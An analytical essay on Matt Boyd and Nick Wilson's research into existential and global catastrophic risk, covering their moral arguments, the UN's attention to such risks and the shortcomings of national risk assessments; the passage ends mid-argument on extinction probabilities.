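# Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson on the Governance of Existential Risk

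## What do Boyd and Wilson argue, and on what moral grounds?

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson are New Zealand researchers who study disasters that could kill a large share of humanity, or all of it. They argue that governments and the United Nations neglect these disasters, and that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning should be enough to show that this is a mistake. Their main papers on the subject, both published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, are a 2020 study of UN documents and a 2023 critique of national risk assessments, in which governments identify and compare nationally significant risks. In a series of articles in the New Zealand journal *Policy Quarterly*, they address the argument to the country's officials and propose measures such as a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks.

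Boyd has a PhD in philosophy and runs Adapt Research, a consultancy in the South Island town of Reefton. Wilson is a research professor of public health at the University of Otago, Wellington, and his health background shows in the pair's liking for counting in life-years, as health economists do when they compare treatments. Boyd also heads Islands for the Future of Humanity, a charitable trust that offers free education about global catastrophes. The trust is tiny, with an income of $2,000 in the year to March 2025, and was registered in October 2024, according to the Charities Register's *Islands for the Future of Humanity* entry. Boyd and Wilson (2021) declared in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* that they had funded that article themselves. Philanthropists paid for their Aotearoa NZ Catastrophe Resilience Project, according to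 *Submission to the New Zealand Government*, a 2023 response by Boyd, Wilson and colleagues to a consultation on infrastructure.

Boyd and Wilson work in a young and fairly small field. For *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched the OpenAlex database for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and got 3,437 hits. That number overstates the size of the field, because people also write of an "existential risk" to a single patient or industry, and filtering left 1,105 documents for the review. Output rose from about ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, and some 60% of publications came from authors in the United States and Britain. Jehn and colleagues discuss Boyd and Wilson's UN study and their papers on AI, on governance and on islands as refuges, and say that the two treat island refuges more explicitly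 than any other authors.

### Catastrophe, extinction and expected harm

Boyd and Wilson define a global catastrophic risk as one that could kill 10% or more of the human population (about 800 million people today), do trillions of dollars of damage, or both. Their list includes pandemics, bioweapons, artificial intelligence, nuclear winter (the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun), supervolcanoes, asteroids and "creeping totalitarianism". Existential risks are the worst of these because they could cause humanity's early extinction or permanently and drastically destroy its potential, a definition Boyd and Wilson take from the philosopher Toby Ord. For example, a nuclear war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild.

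An event can meet the first definition through either deaths or financial losses. Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance*, put the toll of Covid-19 at 27 million excess deaths by June 2023 and many trillions of dollars. Those deaths are about 0.3% of humanity, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold, so Covid-19 qualifies only on its financial losses. The definition therefore groups trillion-dollar shocks, for which recent history offers good evidence, with events that kill 800 million people, for which it offers almost none.

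Boyd and Wilson compare rare disasters with common ones by their expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do, usually per year. Suppose that floods kill five people in a country every year, and that some catastrophe has a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million. The catastrophe's expected toll is 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000, or 100 deaths a year, which is twenty times that of the floods, even though in nearly every year it would kill nobody.

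All the papers share a two-part claim. The first part is that a few extreme events account for most of the expected harm. As evidence, Boyd and colleagues note that Covid-19 caused 95% of all disaster deaths so far this century. This supports less than they want it to, because it shows that a pandemic can kill far more people than earthquakes and storms but not how likely a nuclear winter is. For that they have to rely on estimates, which they took up in 2023.

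Boyd and Wilson also write that for many threats that cut across departments, no person or organisation is accountable for oversight. Boyd returned to the point in 2026, when a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz exposed New Zealand's dependence on imported fuel. Scoop's *Hormuz Crisis Is A Symptom, Not Story* quotes him as denying that foresight had failed. He and his colleagues had published on the vulnerability in 2023, and the foreign ministry had modelled the scenario in July 2025. By his account, officials knew about the risk, but nobody was responsible for acting on it.

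### Why governments look away

The 2021 article offers several explanations. Elections are frequent, so a politician who funds prevention will seldom still be in office when the benefits arrive. If prevention works, no disaster happens and the politician gets no credit. Government departments also work separately. Each is busy with daily operations and thinks its own risks are important, and none is responsible for comparing a solar storm with a pandemic.

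Another explanation is psychological. People judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, and there are no examples of human extinction. They also go numb at very large numbers, so a billion deaths may move them less than one. The last explanation is economic. Protection from a global catastrophe is a public good, which benefits even those who don't pay for it, so markets supply too little of it. Boyd and Wilson conclude that only governments and international agencies can make up the shortfall.

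Boyd and Wilson use Covid-19 to show several of these failures. Experts had warned of coronavirus pandemics since SARS, but New Zealand's plan dealt with influenza, and the country's decision makers had not considered the border closure and managed quarantine they eventually relied on.

These explanations are plausible, but Boyd and Wilson take most of them from other scholars and do not test which matters most. If short election cycles were the main obstacle, they should have stopped climate policy too, because climate change is slow and global, cuts across every department, and will do its worst harm well beyond the next election. Yet New Zealand has a Climate Change Commission, and Boyd and Wilson acknowledge that progress. Perhaps familiarity matters more, in which case the psychological explanation is the one to take most seriously.

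### Counting future New Zealanders

Boyd and Wilson first explained why this neglect would be wrong in *Existential Risks* (2018), and their argument relied heavily on people who do not exist yet. They asked how many New Zealand lives an existential catastrophe would put at risk, and found that the answer depends on two moral choices: whether to count people in the far future as well as those now alive, and whether later years of life count as much as this year's. A society might value all life-years equally, whenever they fall, or count future people at a discount. It might instead count only the living, either valuing all their remaining years fully or giving most weight to the next few.

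The article gives arguments for and against discounting future lives without choosing between them. One argument for discounting is that we already treat closeness as morally relevant. Few would condemn a woman who spent $100,000 on an operation for her sister, even though the same money could have saved a thousand starving children. Distance in time might weaken our obligations in the same way. Boyd and Wilson counter that a society partial to the present might also have to discount past wrongs, including breaches of the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi between the British Crown and Māori. This does not obviously follow, since the people owed redress are often alive today. Boyd and Wilson add that a human life does not lose value over time as money or goods do, so there is no good reason to prefer one discount rate to another.

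The calculation itself assumes a stable population of six million from 2040 and a horizon of 1,000 years. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life-year a century from now counts for 37% of one today, and a life-year five centuries away for less than 1%. Added up, this gives 585 million life-years at risk: 70 million for New Zealanders alive in 2018 and 515 million for those not yet born. The authors then value each life-year at NZ$45,000, roughly the country's GDP per person, and suppose a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming year:

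585 million × NZ$45,000 × 0.001 ≈ NZ$26 billion

That is the most New Zealand could rationally spend on eliminating the risk. The 0.1% is an illustrative assumption. Boyd and Wilson think it may be too low, and cite estimates of 25% and 50% for the whole century, which work out at about 0.3% and 0.7% a year.

They calculated the spending for that one case. Applying their formula to other answers to the moral questions shows how much hangs on them.

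| Who counts, over 1,000 years | Discount rate | Life-years at risk | Maximum spending at a 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0% | about 6,000 million | about NZ$270 billion |
| Everyone | 1% | 585 million | NZ$26 billion |
| Everyone | 3% | 186 million | NZ$8.4 billion |
| People alive in 2018 | 1% | 70 million | NZ$3.2 billion |
| People alive in 2018 | 3% | 53 million | NZ$2.4 billion |

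The figures for the living look too low. Seventy million life-years among nearly five million people is about 14 each, whereas someone with 40 years left has about 33 even after discounting at 1%. The article also says the unborn would dominate the count within ten years, which is impossible in a country with some 60,000 births a year. The total of 585 million life-years holds up, but the share belonging to people already alive should probably be more than twice as large, which would justify spending around NZ$7 billion for their sake alone. The error weakens the case Boyd and Wilson went on to make.

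In 2018, though, Boyd and Wilson concluded that the public, not experts, should choose among the rows of such a table. The public would do this through surveys, citizens' juries and hui (Māori assemblies), with Māori views an essential part of the result. Officials would know which calculation to do only after that. Boyd and Wilson have since helped to run a survey, and Kerr, Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks*, report that most New Zealanders want planning and strategy for such events. People could want this while holding almost any view of what we owe to people born in 2500, so the question of which row the public would choose remains open.

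### From future generations to people alive now

In 2021 Boyd and Wilson recommended a "long-termist perspective" and wrote of the immense value of intelligent life if Earth is the only place that has it. By 2023 they had changed their minds, and argued that existential risks deserve priority even if one counts only people alive today and looks only one year ahead. They made this argument in a summary of their new *Risk Analysis* paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers are longtermists, people who hold that protecting the far future is among our most important moral tasks. A longtermist perspective, they wrote, "is not needed" and may make it harder to get these risks onto the agenda.

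This is partly tactical. In a comment on the same forum about a public debate over AI and extinction, Boyd complained that "focusing on x-risk [existential risk] alienates too many people". He argued that governments and voters already care about catastrophe, and that a disaster that killed 1% of humanity would be reason enough to build institutions, which could then also work on extinction.

Future people still figure in the argument, but now in deciding who pays rather than in measuring the harm. Boyd and colleagues want the state to borrow for resilience now and spread repayment over the life of whatever it builds, so that later beneficiaries contribute their share.

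The two versions have different weak points. The 2018 one depends on the premise that people not yet born have a moral claim on us, which a critic can deny. On "person-affecting" views of morality, an act is wrong only if it is bad for somebody. Boyd and Wilson reply that a policy which predictably kills people in 300 years seems wrong whoever they turn out to be, and that those people would regret our decision. That reply works well for nuclear waste but poorly for extinction, which leaves nobody to regret the decision. Their better argument comes from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that much of what we do now, in science or culture for instance, would lose its point if humanity were about to end. But that makes extinction bad for people alive now, so it already points towards the later version.

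The 2023 version requires much less moral agreement, since nearly everyone accepts that a government should protect its living citizens. Critics can still dispute the probability of a catastrophe. If one would kill all five million or so New Zealanders, a yearly chance of one in a thousand means about 5,000 expected deaths a year, which would make prevention as serious a priority as anything in the health budget. A chance of one in a million means about five. The 2018 argument could offset an error of that size by counting more centuries of future people at a low discount rate, but the 2023 argument can't because it counts only people alive now. Boyd and Wilson admit that the probabilities are highly uncertain, but reply that the same is true of many risks governments already assess.

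A critic of either version can also doubt that the money would buy much safety. The NZ$26 billion is the price of eliminating the risk, and New Zealand cannot eliminate nuclear war. Boyd and Wilson know this, and they advise the country to concentrate on threats that might start there and on those it is unusually well placed to survive.

Boyd and Wilson's newer argument makes a good case for preparing for very large catastrophes but a weaker one for singling out extinction, a drawback they do not dwell on. If only present lives count, a disaster that kills everyone is just a quarter worse than one that kills 80% of us. If future lives count fully, the loss also includes all the generations that would have followed. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Jehn and colleagues cite work by the risk researcher Seth Baum and others concluding that most measures against global catastrophe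 can be justified on near-term grounds, while some make sense only if the long-term future counts.

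## Does the United Nations neglect existential risks?

The charge that the UN neglects existential risks began with a count by Boyd and Wilson (2020). In *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, they counted 97 mentions of existential risks in the UN Digital Library, the organisation's online archive. Of these, 67 (69%) concerned nuclear war. The remaining 30 concerned either other existential risks or existential risk as a category.

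Boyd and Wilson concluded that the UN pays too little attention to existential risks. Because many of these risks need a global response, they urged member states to press for action on artificial intelligence, synthetic biology (the engineering of living organisms), geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) and supervolcanic eruptions. They offered as models the existing efforts against nuclear war and near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets whose orbits pass close to Earth's).

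### What 97 mentions can show

Counting mentions is a fair way to measure the UN's attention to a risk, but a poor way to measure whether it is doing enough. Nuclear war accounts for most of the mentions, but the nuclear powers are not disarming. Boyd and Wilson think the work on near-Earth objects is good enough to copy, even though these objects share the other 30 mentions with all the remaining risks.

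The count also lacks a baseline, because nobody knows how many mentions would be enough. If UN documents had mentioned nuclear war 33 times instead of 67, the share of mentions going to other risks would rise from 31% to 48%, even with no additional mentions of AI or volcanoes. Older subjects have also had more time to accumulate mentions in an archive, and diplomats have been arguing about nuclear weapons since the 1940s.

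The count also depends on vocabulary. UN officials can work on pandemics or climate change without calling either "existential", so a search for existential risks would miss much of what the UN's health agency, climate convention and climate science panel produce. The count therefore suggests that UN documents seldom presented anything but nuclear war as a threat to humanity's survival. Whether the UN was neglecting the threats themselves has to be judged by what its institutions do.

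### What the institutions cover

In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (2024), Rhodes and Kemp, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), examined eight hazards. For each, they listed the relevant treaties, international organisations and networks of experts or campaigners, then judged what was missing. They did the same for inequality and ecological collapse, which they treated as drivers of catastrophe. The chapter reprints a 2019 report, so it describes the world at about the time of the UN count.

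Their findings on the four threats that worried Boyd and Wilson support the charge of neglect better than the count does.

| Threat | What existed in 2019 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Statements of principle and voluntary safety work by companies and researchers | Any international law on developing very advanced AI |
| Synthetic biology | A treaty banning biological weapons, in force since 1975 | Inspections, and more than three support staff |
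| Solar geoengineering | A 1976 ban on hostile uses and a non-binding decision against large projects | Binding rules for civilian research or use |
| Supervolcanoes | Networks of scientists and observatories | A global body with a mandate, standard alert levels and plans for the aftermath |

Volcanoes are perhaps the clearest case. Rhodes and Kemp estimate that super-eruptions happen about once every 17,000 years, and globally catastrophic asteroid impacts once every several hundred thousand, yet asteroids get far more organised attention. UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, calls super-eruptions a threat to humankind in the overview of its geohazards programme. A word search would count that mention as attention, but Rhodes and Kemp could find no work on super-eruptions in the programme itself.

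The treaty banning biological weapons covers synthetic biology and other new technology, but it has no system for verifying compliance because negotiators failed to agree on one in the early 2000s. The sister treaty on chemical weapons has an organisation that carries out inspections, with about 500 staff and a yearly budget of around €70 million. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, describe how Russia accused Ukraine and the United States in 2022 of breaking the biological treaty. Russia took its complaint to the Security Council, which rejected a draft resolution for an investigation, largely for lack of evidence. Without inspectors, the treaty offers no routine way to settle such an accusation.

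Rhodes and Kemp's work also partly answers the objection to the count about vocabulary. They found that climate change was among the best covered hazards, but the institutions concentrate on average outcomes. None had a mechanism for responding rapidly to an approaching tipping point or for recovering from an unforeseen climate catastrophe. The UN can therefore discuss the climate constantly and hardly mention climate catastrophe. If so, the scarcity of the word "existential" reflects a real gap in what it discusses.

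Overall, they found that international law covers several of these hazards but usually without effective enforcement, and that no central body has the power to foresee global catastrophes or coordinate a response. The map is deliberately selective, and the judgments of adequacy are Boyd and Wilson's own. Still, the lack of an inspectorate is much better evidence of neglect than the absence of a particular word.

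### The two models

The nuclear arrangements consist mostly of law. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, five recognised nuclear powers commit to disarm and the other members forgo nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civil nuclear programmes. Regional treaties keep nuclear weapons out of the whole southern hemisphere, and a 2017 treaty bans them for the states that join it.

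Sundaram and Mani attribute large reductions in the two biggest arsenals to agreements between Washington and Moscow and to unilateral cuts in 1991. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea left it, and all four have nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia have abandoned several of their agreements, and the last one limiting their arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026. Rhodes and Kemp had already judged that the cuts were too small to rule out a nuclear winter, and they found very little preparation for the aftermath of a large nuclear war. As a model, nuclear arms control shows that rivals can agree to limit a dangerous technology, but also that they can easily abandon such agreements.

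The arrangements for near-Earth objects depend on expert cooperation. In 2013 the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space made recommendations that led to two new bodies. The International Asteroid Warning Network, which has more than 70 signatories, finds and tracks dangerous objects. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group brings together countries with space agencies to plan how to deflect a dangerous object, and the UN's space office acts as its secretariat.

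This system was tested when astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in late 2024 and soon put its chance of hitting Earth at more than 1%, the threshold for an international response. The network shared information with governments and organised more observations, which had ruled out the danger by April 2025. Kofler, in *Near Earth Asteroids*, sees the episode as proof of the UN's vital role, but Kofler works for the UN space office and is not a neutral judge. The asteroid was only about 60 metres across, while one would have to be more than a kilometre across to cool the whole planet. The case showed that the system can detect a threat and communicate it, but not that people would survive an impact. There is still little preparation for a strike that nobody can prevent. Governments have not agreed on whether a deflection mission could use nuclear explosives, and much of the work depends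 on a few agencies, above all NASA.

Others have since drawn the same lesson from asteroids as Boyd and Wilson. In *Conclusion*, written for the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks Report 2026*, Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape contrast the 1% threshold with the possible collapse of the AMOC, the system of Atlantic currents that carries heat northwards. They consider this much more likely than an impact, and no comparable mechanism exists for it. Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth’s Stability, New Report Warns* (2025) lists the report's five subjects as climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making and asteroids. Even this specialist report does not treat geoengineering and supervolcanoes as separate subjects, so the UN is not alone in passing over them.

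Boyd and Wilson call only loosely for new treaties. They ask for "appropriate action", which leaves open which of their two models each risk should follow. The nuclear weapons model relies on binding law and inspections, and the asteroid model on shared data and joint planning. The asteroid model suits supervolcanoes fairly well because no country gains from an eruption, although nobody can deflect one, so most of the effort would have to go into food supplies and recovery. AI and synthetic biology look more like nuclear weapons, since a country that holds back may fall behind one that does not. They are also harder to police, because the same laboratory or data centre can serve peaceful and dangerous purposes. Geoengineering falls somewhere between the two models, as a single country might try it for what it considers good reasons.

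### What policymakers think

In *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) asked 16 people in late 2019 and 2020 why officials don't close gaps that seem so plain. Some were civil servants at the UN, the European Commission, the US Congress and the British government, and others worked for companies or civil society groups. All had roles connected with AI or biotechnology. The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes and covered the dangers of the next 50 to 100 years, how well current governance deals with them and what prevents improvement.

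The researchers sorted the answers into four themes. The most striking was widespread scepticism about existing arrangements. A UN policy lead on health security said in early 2020 that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". Interviewees were also realistic about power. One intergovernmental official said that the World Bank and the World Health Organization have little incentive to look at risk, because their staff respond to the news cycle, to mandates from member states and to rival agencies competing for budgets. But many believed that individuals could have influence by choosing their words well, and several put more hope in scientists, funders and industry standards than in governments.

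One interviewee thought that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and preferred "tail end risk mitigation". If officials avoid alarming terms on purpose, the UN count will miss some of their work because it searches for those terms. But another interviewee described helping a congressional staffer change a few words in a directive, which sent a significant amount of money to ethics research. The wording of official documents can matter a good deal, so Boyd and Wilson had reason to examine it.

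Sixteen people recruited through contacts cannot represent the world's policymakers, and Nathan and Hyams do not claim that they do. Not all of the sixteen worked on catastrophic threats. The study is more useful for its distinction between risks that are neglected almost by accident, because officials are overstretched, and risks that go unmanaged because of rivalry between powerful states or short election cycles. Nathan and Hyams cite Boyd and Wilson's appeal for more UN attention as a response to the first kind, and it makes sense there. A volcano programme could well start because a few member states asked for one, but an appeal at the UN is much less likely to persuade great powers to restrain their military AI.

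### Could global security concentrate power?

Some critics worry more about what the UN might do in humanity's name than about it doing too little. Hobson and Corry (2023) raise this objection in *Existential security* against Nathan Sears, a scholar who had proposed a security policy for the survival of humanity. They do not discuss Boyd and Wilson, but the objection applies to anyone who wants governments to treat extinction as a security problem.

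They start from securitisation theory, which holds that calling something a threat to survival helps to justify exceptional measures against it, as already happens in national security. They argue that applying this idea to the whole planet raises the question of who speaks for "humanity", a category from which powerful groups have often excluded other people. Risk makes the problem worse because, unlike a fairly direct threat such as an army at the border, a risk may be distant and uncertain, so there is no obvious point at which precautions should stop. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis, which they read as leading to planetary surveillance. They fear that existential security would in practice mean a global elite pursuing its own interests and presenting them as everybody's.

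The nuclear model partly supports their view. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers, which are also the permanent members of the Security Council, each with a veto. The Council has enforced the rules against other countries acquiring nuclear weapons but has never enforced the five powers' own promise to disarm.

The asteroid model is a good reply to this objection. It involves no emergency powers, the participants share their data, and any UN member can join the space committee, whose recommendations go to the General Assembly. The mission planning group does favour countries with space programmes, but that is far from planetary policing. Boyd and Wilson also want governments to publish their assessments and let citizens deliberate on them, which is the opposite of rule by a security elite. Leaving a technology ungoverned does not spread power either. According to Rhodes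 and Kemp, the companies building advanced AI were largely regulating themselves in 2019. The objection is strongest against measures that need coercion. On Boyd and Wilson's list, those are the measures for AI and synthetic biology, and the two have not said who should enforce them.

### What the UN has done since 2020

The UN's language has changed a great deal. In 2021 Secretary-General António Guterres called for an effort to define and identify "extreme, catastrophic and existential risks". In the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024, member states acknowledged that such risks were rising and named nuclear war among them. Existential risk is now a category in UN documents, so a new search would probably find more references to it. The Pact gives the subject the attention Boyd and Wilson had asked for, but they complained in 2025 that it lacks developed mechanisms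 for putting its words into practice.

The most detailed response came from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) asked experts which of the two bodies' 302 catalogued hazards could escalate into a global catastrophe. They drew on 254 responses, a literature review and two rounds of consultation. The top ten hazards include pandemics, volcanic gases, nuclear winter and international armed conflict. Stauffer and colleagues added climate change and AI after respondents pointed out that the catalogue lacked them.

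The ranking measures the share of people answering about each hazard who thought it could escalate, not how likely or harmful the hazard is. All 26 who gave a view on armed conflict thought it could escalate, for example, compared with only 38 of 77 for flash floods. A hazard needed just five answers to qualify. This may be why harmful algal blooms and the "Internet of things" made the top ten while asteroids did not.

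Stauffer and colleagues conclude that present governance is "not fit for purpose" for worst-case scenarios, and that central parts of government should probably take charge of them instead of leaving them to emergency agencies. They put the chance of an eruption of magnitude 7 or more at one in six per century and note that no global fund exists to prepare for one. Boyd and Wilson had already made similar arguments. The report carries a UN logo, but only one of its seven authors worked for the UN, and four came from CSER or the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which paid for the survey and the literature review. The report is therefore better evidence that specialists in catastrophic risk have gained a hearing at the UN than that the UN has changed its approach.

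Ordinary disaster policy has moved less. It is based on the Sendai Framework, the 2015 UN agreement that guides how countries reduce disaster risk until 2030. Rhodes and Kemp found that the framework concentrates on natural hazards below the catastrophic scale, and doubted that it could do much about other hazards. According to Boyd and Wilson, UNDRR admits in the UN's 2025 Global Assessment Report a failure to account for events that happen once in 100 or even 1,000 years. The admission is welcome, though a super-eruption is about seventeen times rarer than a once-in-1,000-years event. The report also attributes 95% of recorded economic losses to earthquakes, floods, storms, droughts and heatwaves, but this figure leaves out pandemics. The report meets Boyd and Wilson's request only in diagnosing the problem.

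The UN's 2025 hazard profiles, which update the catalogue behind the 2023 survey, are similarly mixed. They include asteroid impacts and large eruptions, but Boyd and Wilson object that they omit nuclear war and food system failures. The nuclear omission may be smaller than it sounds, since the UN lists armed conflict elsewhere and the 2023 survey found "nuclear agents" in the earlier catalogue. But a country planning from the profiles would find nuclear weapons and war under separate headings, and would not find the resulting famine listed at all.

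In December 2024, the General Assembly decided to set up an independent scientific panel on the physical effects and social consequences of nuclear war, with a report due in 2027. The panel could fill part of the gap in planning for the aftermath, which matters greatly to a country like New Zealand that might avoid attack but lose its trade. It does not fulfil the 2020 appeal, however, because nuclear war was the one threat that Boyd and Wilson thought the UN was already discussing.

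Governance of AI has changed more than that of the other three threats on Boyd and Wilson's list. An advisory body that Guterres set up in 2023 published *Governing AI for Humanity* the following year, with seven recommendations for closing gaps in international governance. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members are to produce yearly assessments without prescribing policy. This is part of what Boyd and Wilson wanted, but the panel resembles the UN's climate panel more than its nuclear inspectorate, because it can inform governments of a danger without having the power to make any company or country stop.

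Gerundino, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Solutions for frontier AI safety*, doubt that multilateral action will produce effective measures in time. They blame the dominance of private companies, low spending on safety, reliance on voluntary measures and the state of world politics. They propose an international network of scientists to do safety research, build shared tools and draft standards, which formal bodies could adopt later. This is much like the asteroid arrangements, but it would be more difficult because AI companies, unlike astronomers, compete with one another.

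It is doubtful how much the 2020 paper contributed to this. UNDRR and the International Science Council commissioned Sundaram and Mani's review as background for the 2023 survey, which both reviewers helped write. The review cites Boyd and Wilson for the idea that preventing catastrophe is a global public good, for the need for a global response and for some reasons why governance lags behind. People who advised the UN therefore knew the paper by 2025 at the latest, but they cited it for general points and not for its count. The paper also appears in a monthly list from CSER, which uses a machine-learning model to find relevant publications and warns that inclusion is not an endorsement. Sundaram and Mani attribute the growing interest in these risks to Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine, which seem much more likely causes than a journal article.

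## What do national risk registers leave out, and why?

The UN can urge countries to prepare for catastrophes, but national governments hold most of the money and staff. Many governments use a national risk assessment to help decide what to prepare for. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reviewed the assessments of twenty members in *National Risk Assessments* (2018). In *Assumptions, uncertainty, and catastrophic/existential risk* (2022; final version in *Risk Analysis*, 2023), Boyd and Wilson argue that national risk assessments are seriously flawed because officials seldom explain or justify the assumptions that determine which risks rank highest, and because they omit almost all of the largest risks.

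### How an assessment works

Officials start by listing things that could go wrong, such as floods, epidemics and terrorist attacks. For each, they write a scenario, and experts estimate how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Officials then usually plot the scenarios on a risk matrix, a coloured grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. In *Disasters and Emergencies in Switzerland 2025* (2025), the Federal Office for Civil Protection tells the public that a risk is greater the nearer it is to the top right. For attacks and other deliberate acts, where likelihood is hard to estimate, the Swiss experts judge plausibility instead.

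A national risk register may be public or secret. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review* describes one of each in Britain, a classified assessment that guides the government's plans and a public version called the National Risk Register.

### Four assumptions behind the ranking

To show how much depends on the method, Boyd and Wilson invented six risks, labelled A to F, with different probabilities and consequences. They ranked these by expected deaths while varying four assumptions:

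- the scenario, which was either a challenging one or the worst case
- the time horizon, which was one year or 50
- the discount rate, which was 0% or 3%
- the decision rule, which turns the estimates into an order of priority

The ranking changed in seven of their eight analyses.

A simpler example, not from the paper, shows how this can happen. Suppose risk P causes 100 expected deaths every year, while risk Q causes none in the first year, five in the second, ten in the third and so on.

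| Method of counting | Risk P | Risk Q | Higher priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 100 | 0 | P |
| 50 years, no discounting | 5,000 | 6,125 | Q |
| 50 years, 3% discount rate after the first year | about 2,650 | about 2,459 | P |

Q causes more deaths than P only from the 22nd year onwards. A one-year assessment leaves out those deaths, and a 3% discount rate gives them less weight, so that a death in the 50th year counts for less than a quarter of one today. None of this makes either ranking wrong. The legal scholar and economist Viscusi, for instance, argues that governments should discount harms to later generations in the same way as harms to the present one. But a minister who saw only the ranking would not know that it depended on the discount rate.

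Real assessments involve the same choices. Hilton, a research affiliate at CSER, told a House of Lords committee in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that Britain had shortened its horizon from five years to two in 2019, which counts against risks like Q, such as a new technology. The evidence drew on interviews with a dozen current and former civil servants. Officials had also based their worst case for pandemic influenza on what was reasonable for the health service to plan for, so a judgement about what the government could manage looked like a measurement of the danger. The committee's report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), called for the government to publish more of its assessment.

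Boyd and Wilson show that a ranking means little unless readers know the assumptions behind it. The seven out of eight figure does not measure how often real rankings would change, because they chose the six risks to make a point. If one risk were much larger than the others, it would rank first under almost any assumptions.

### The case against the risk matrix

Boyd and Wilson also object to the matrix itself. When they plotted their six risks, B, D and F clustered near the top right, where a matrix would mark all three as high priorities. Yet D's expected deaths were twenty times B's. A reader who sees only the colour misses this difference, because each cell covers a wide range of likelihoods and impacts.

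The problem is worst at the top of the scale, where the last category has no upper limit. In the British system that Hilton described, any event with more than 1,000 deaths got the maximum impact score of 5. Two events with a 10% likelihood, one killing 2,000 people and the other 200,000, would fall in the same cell, although their expected tolls are 200 and 20,000. Hilton calculated that Covid-19 would have scored 7 or 8 if the scale had continued. The problem persists in the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), which rates a pandemic, a national power cut and a failure of the water supply all as catastrophic.

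Boyd and Wilson would replace the matrix with a ranking by expected harm, calculated using a scenario type, time horizon and discount rate agreed beforehand. They also suggest a treemap, a chart that gives each risk a rectangle in proportion to its toll. Covid-19 would fill nearly all of a treemap of disasters from the first two decades of this century.

A single ranking hides the difference between frequent small harms and rare large ones, a drawback that Boyd and Wilson say little about. A flood that kills ten people every year and a disaster that kills 100,000 once in 10,000 years have the same expected toll, but a government needs flood defences for one and perhaps food reserves for the other. The matrix at least shows likelihood and impact separately. Publishing the scatterplot that Boyd and Wilson drew for their six risks, with numbers on both axes, would do the same without the misleading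 colours.

Boyd and Wilson have since decided that even a good ranking of risks would not be enough. In *Substantial progress on national resilience briefing* (2026), they call for a companion list of possible protective measures, so that people can debate how to respond as well as which risks to worry about.

### Which catastrophes are missing?

Boyd and Wilson examined five national risk assessments and found few, if any, global catastrophic risks in them. The Norwegian assessment contains only one sentence on the possibility that a large eruption could cool the Earth by several degrees, though this might have been the worst event in the document.

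Kevin Kohler's *National risk assessments of cross-border risks* (2023), written for the Center for Security Studies in Zurich, compared how nine European countries and the insurer Swiss Re assessed power shortages, nuclear accidents, pandemics, space weather and volcanic eruptions. Their estimates differed considerably, even though the countries face similar dangers. According to Boyd and Wilson's summary, Covid-19 had already exceeded the worst pandemic scenario in most of the assessments. Only Switzerland and the Netherlands had impact categories that went roughly that high, and even those could not have distinguished Covid-19 from something worse.

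Some omissions follow from explicit rules. Hilton reported that Britain left out scenarios less likely than one in 100,000 a year. This rule would exclude a disaster just below the cut-off that would kill everyone in Britain, about 69 million people, even though its expected toll would be nearly 700 deaths a year. But the cut-off cannot explain every gap, since a super-eruption, at roughly one in 17,000 years, is well above it.

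Habit probably explains more of the omissions. British officials added volcanic ash to their national register only in 2012, after Icelandic eruptions in 2010 and 2011 disrupted the country, although there was good evidence of such events from the 1700s. Their public register had also put the toll of a new infectious disease at up to 100 deaths, which helps explain why the country prepared for influenza and little else. Stauffer and colleagues also complained in their UN report that risk assessments favour frequent events and known threats.

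The European Commission already recommends that countries include any risk, however rare, that would probably cost more than 0.6% of national income, and that they ideally look at least 25 to 35 years ahead. Boyd and Wilson point out that following this guidance would mean including every global catastrophic risk.

Government may still be working on a risk that is missing from the register. Defence ministries, for example, plan for nuclear war and may not share those plans with the officials who handle floods. But if a register is meant partly to compare all national risks, leaving out the largest ones defeats that purpose.

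### How likely would extinction have to be?

The 2023 paper's most ambitious claim is that several existential risks each have a higher expected toll than all ordinary natural hazards combined. As in their wider argument from present lives, Boyd and Wilson count only people now alive and look only one year ahead. They also leave out the more likely versions of each risk, in which some people survive, so their estimate is cautious in that respect.

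The claim depends on how likely extinction is. Ordinary disasters such as floods, storms and earthquakes kill roughly 50,000 people a year, out of a world population of about 8.2 billion. An event that killed everyone would cause the same expected number of deaths if its yearly probability were 50,000 ÷ 8.2 billion, or about one in 164,000. If the probability is higher than that, extinction is the larger expected harm.

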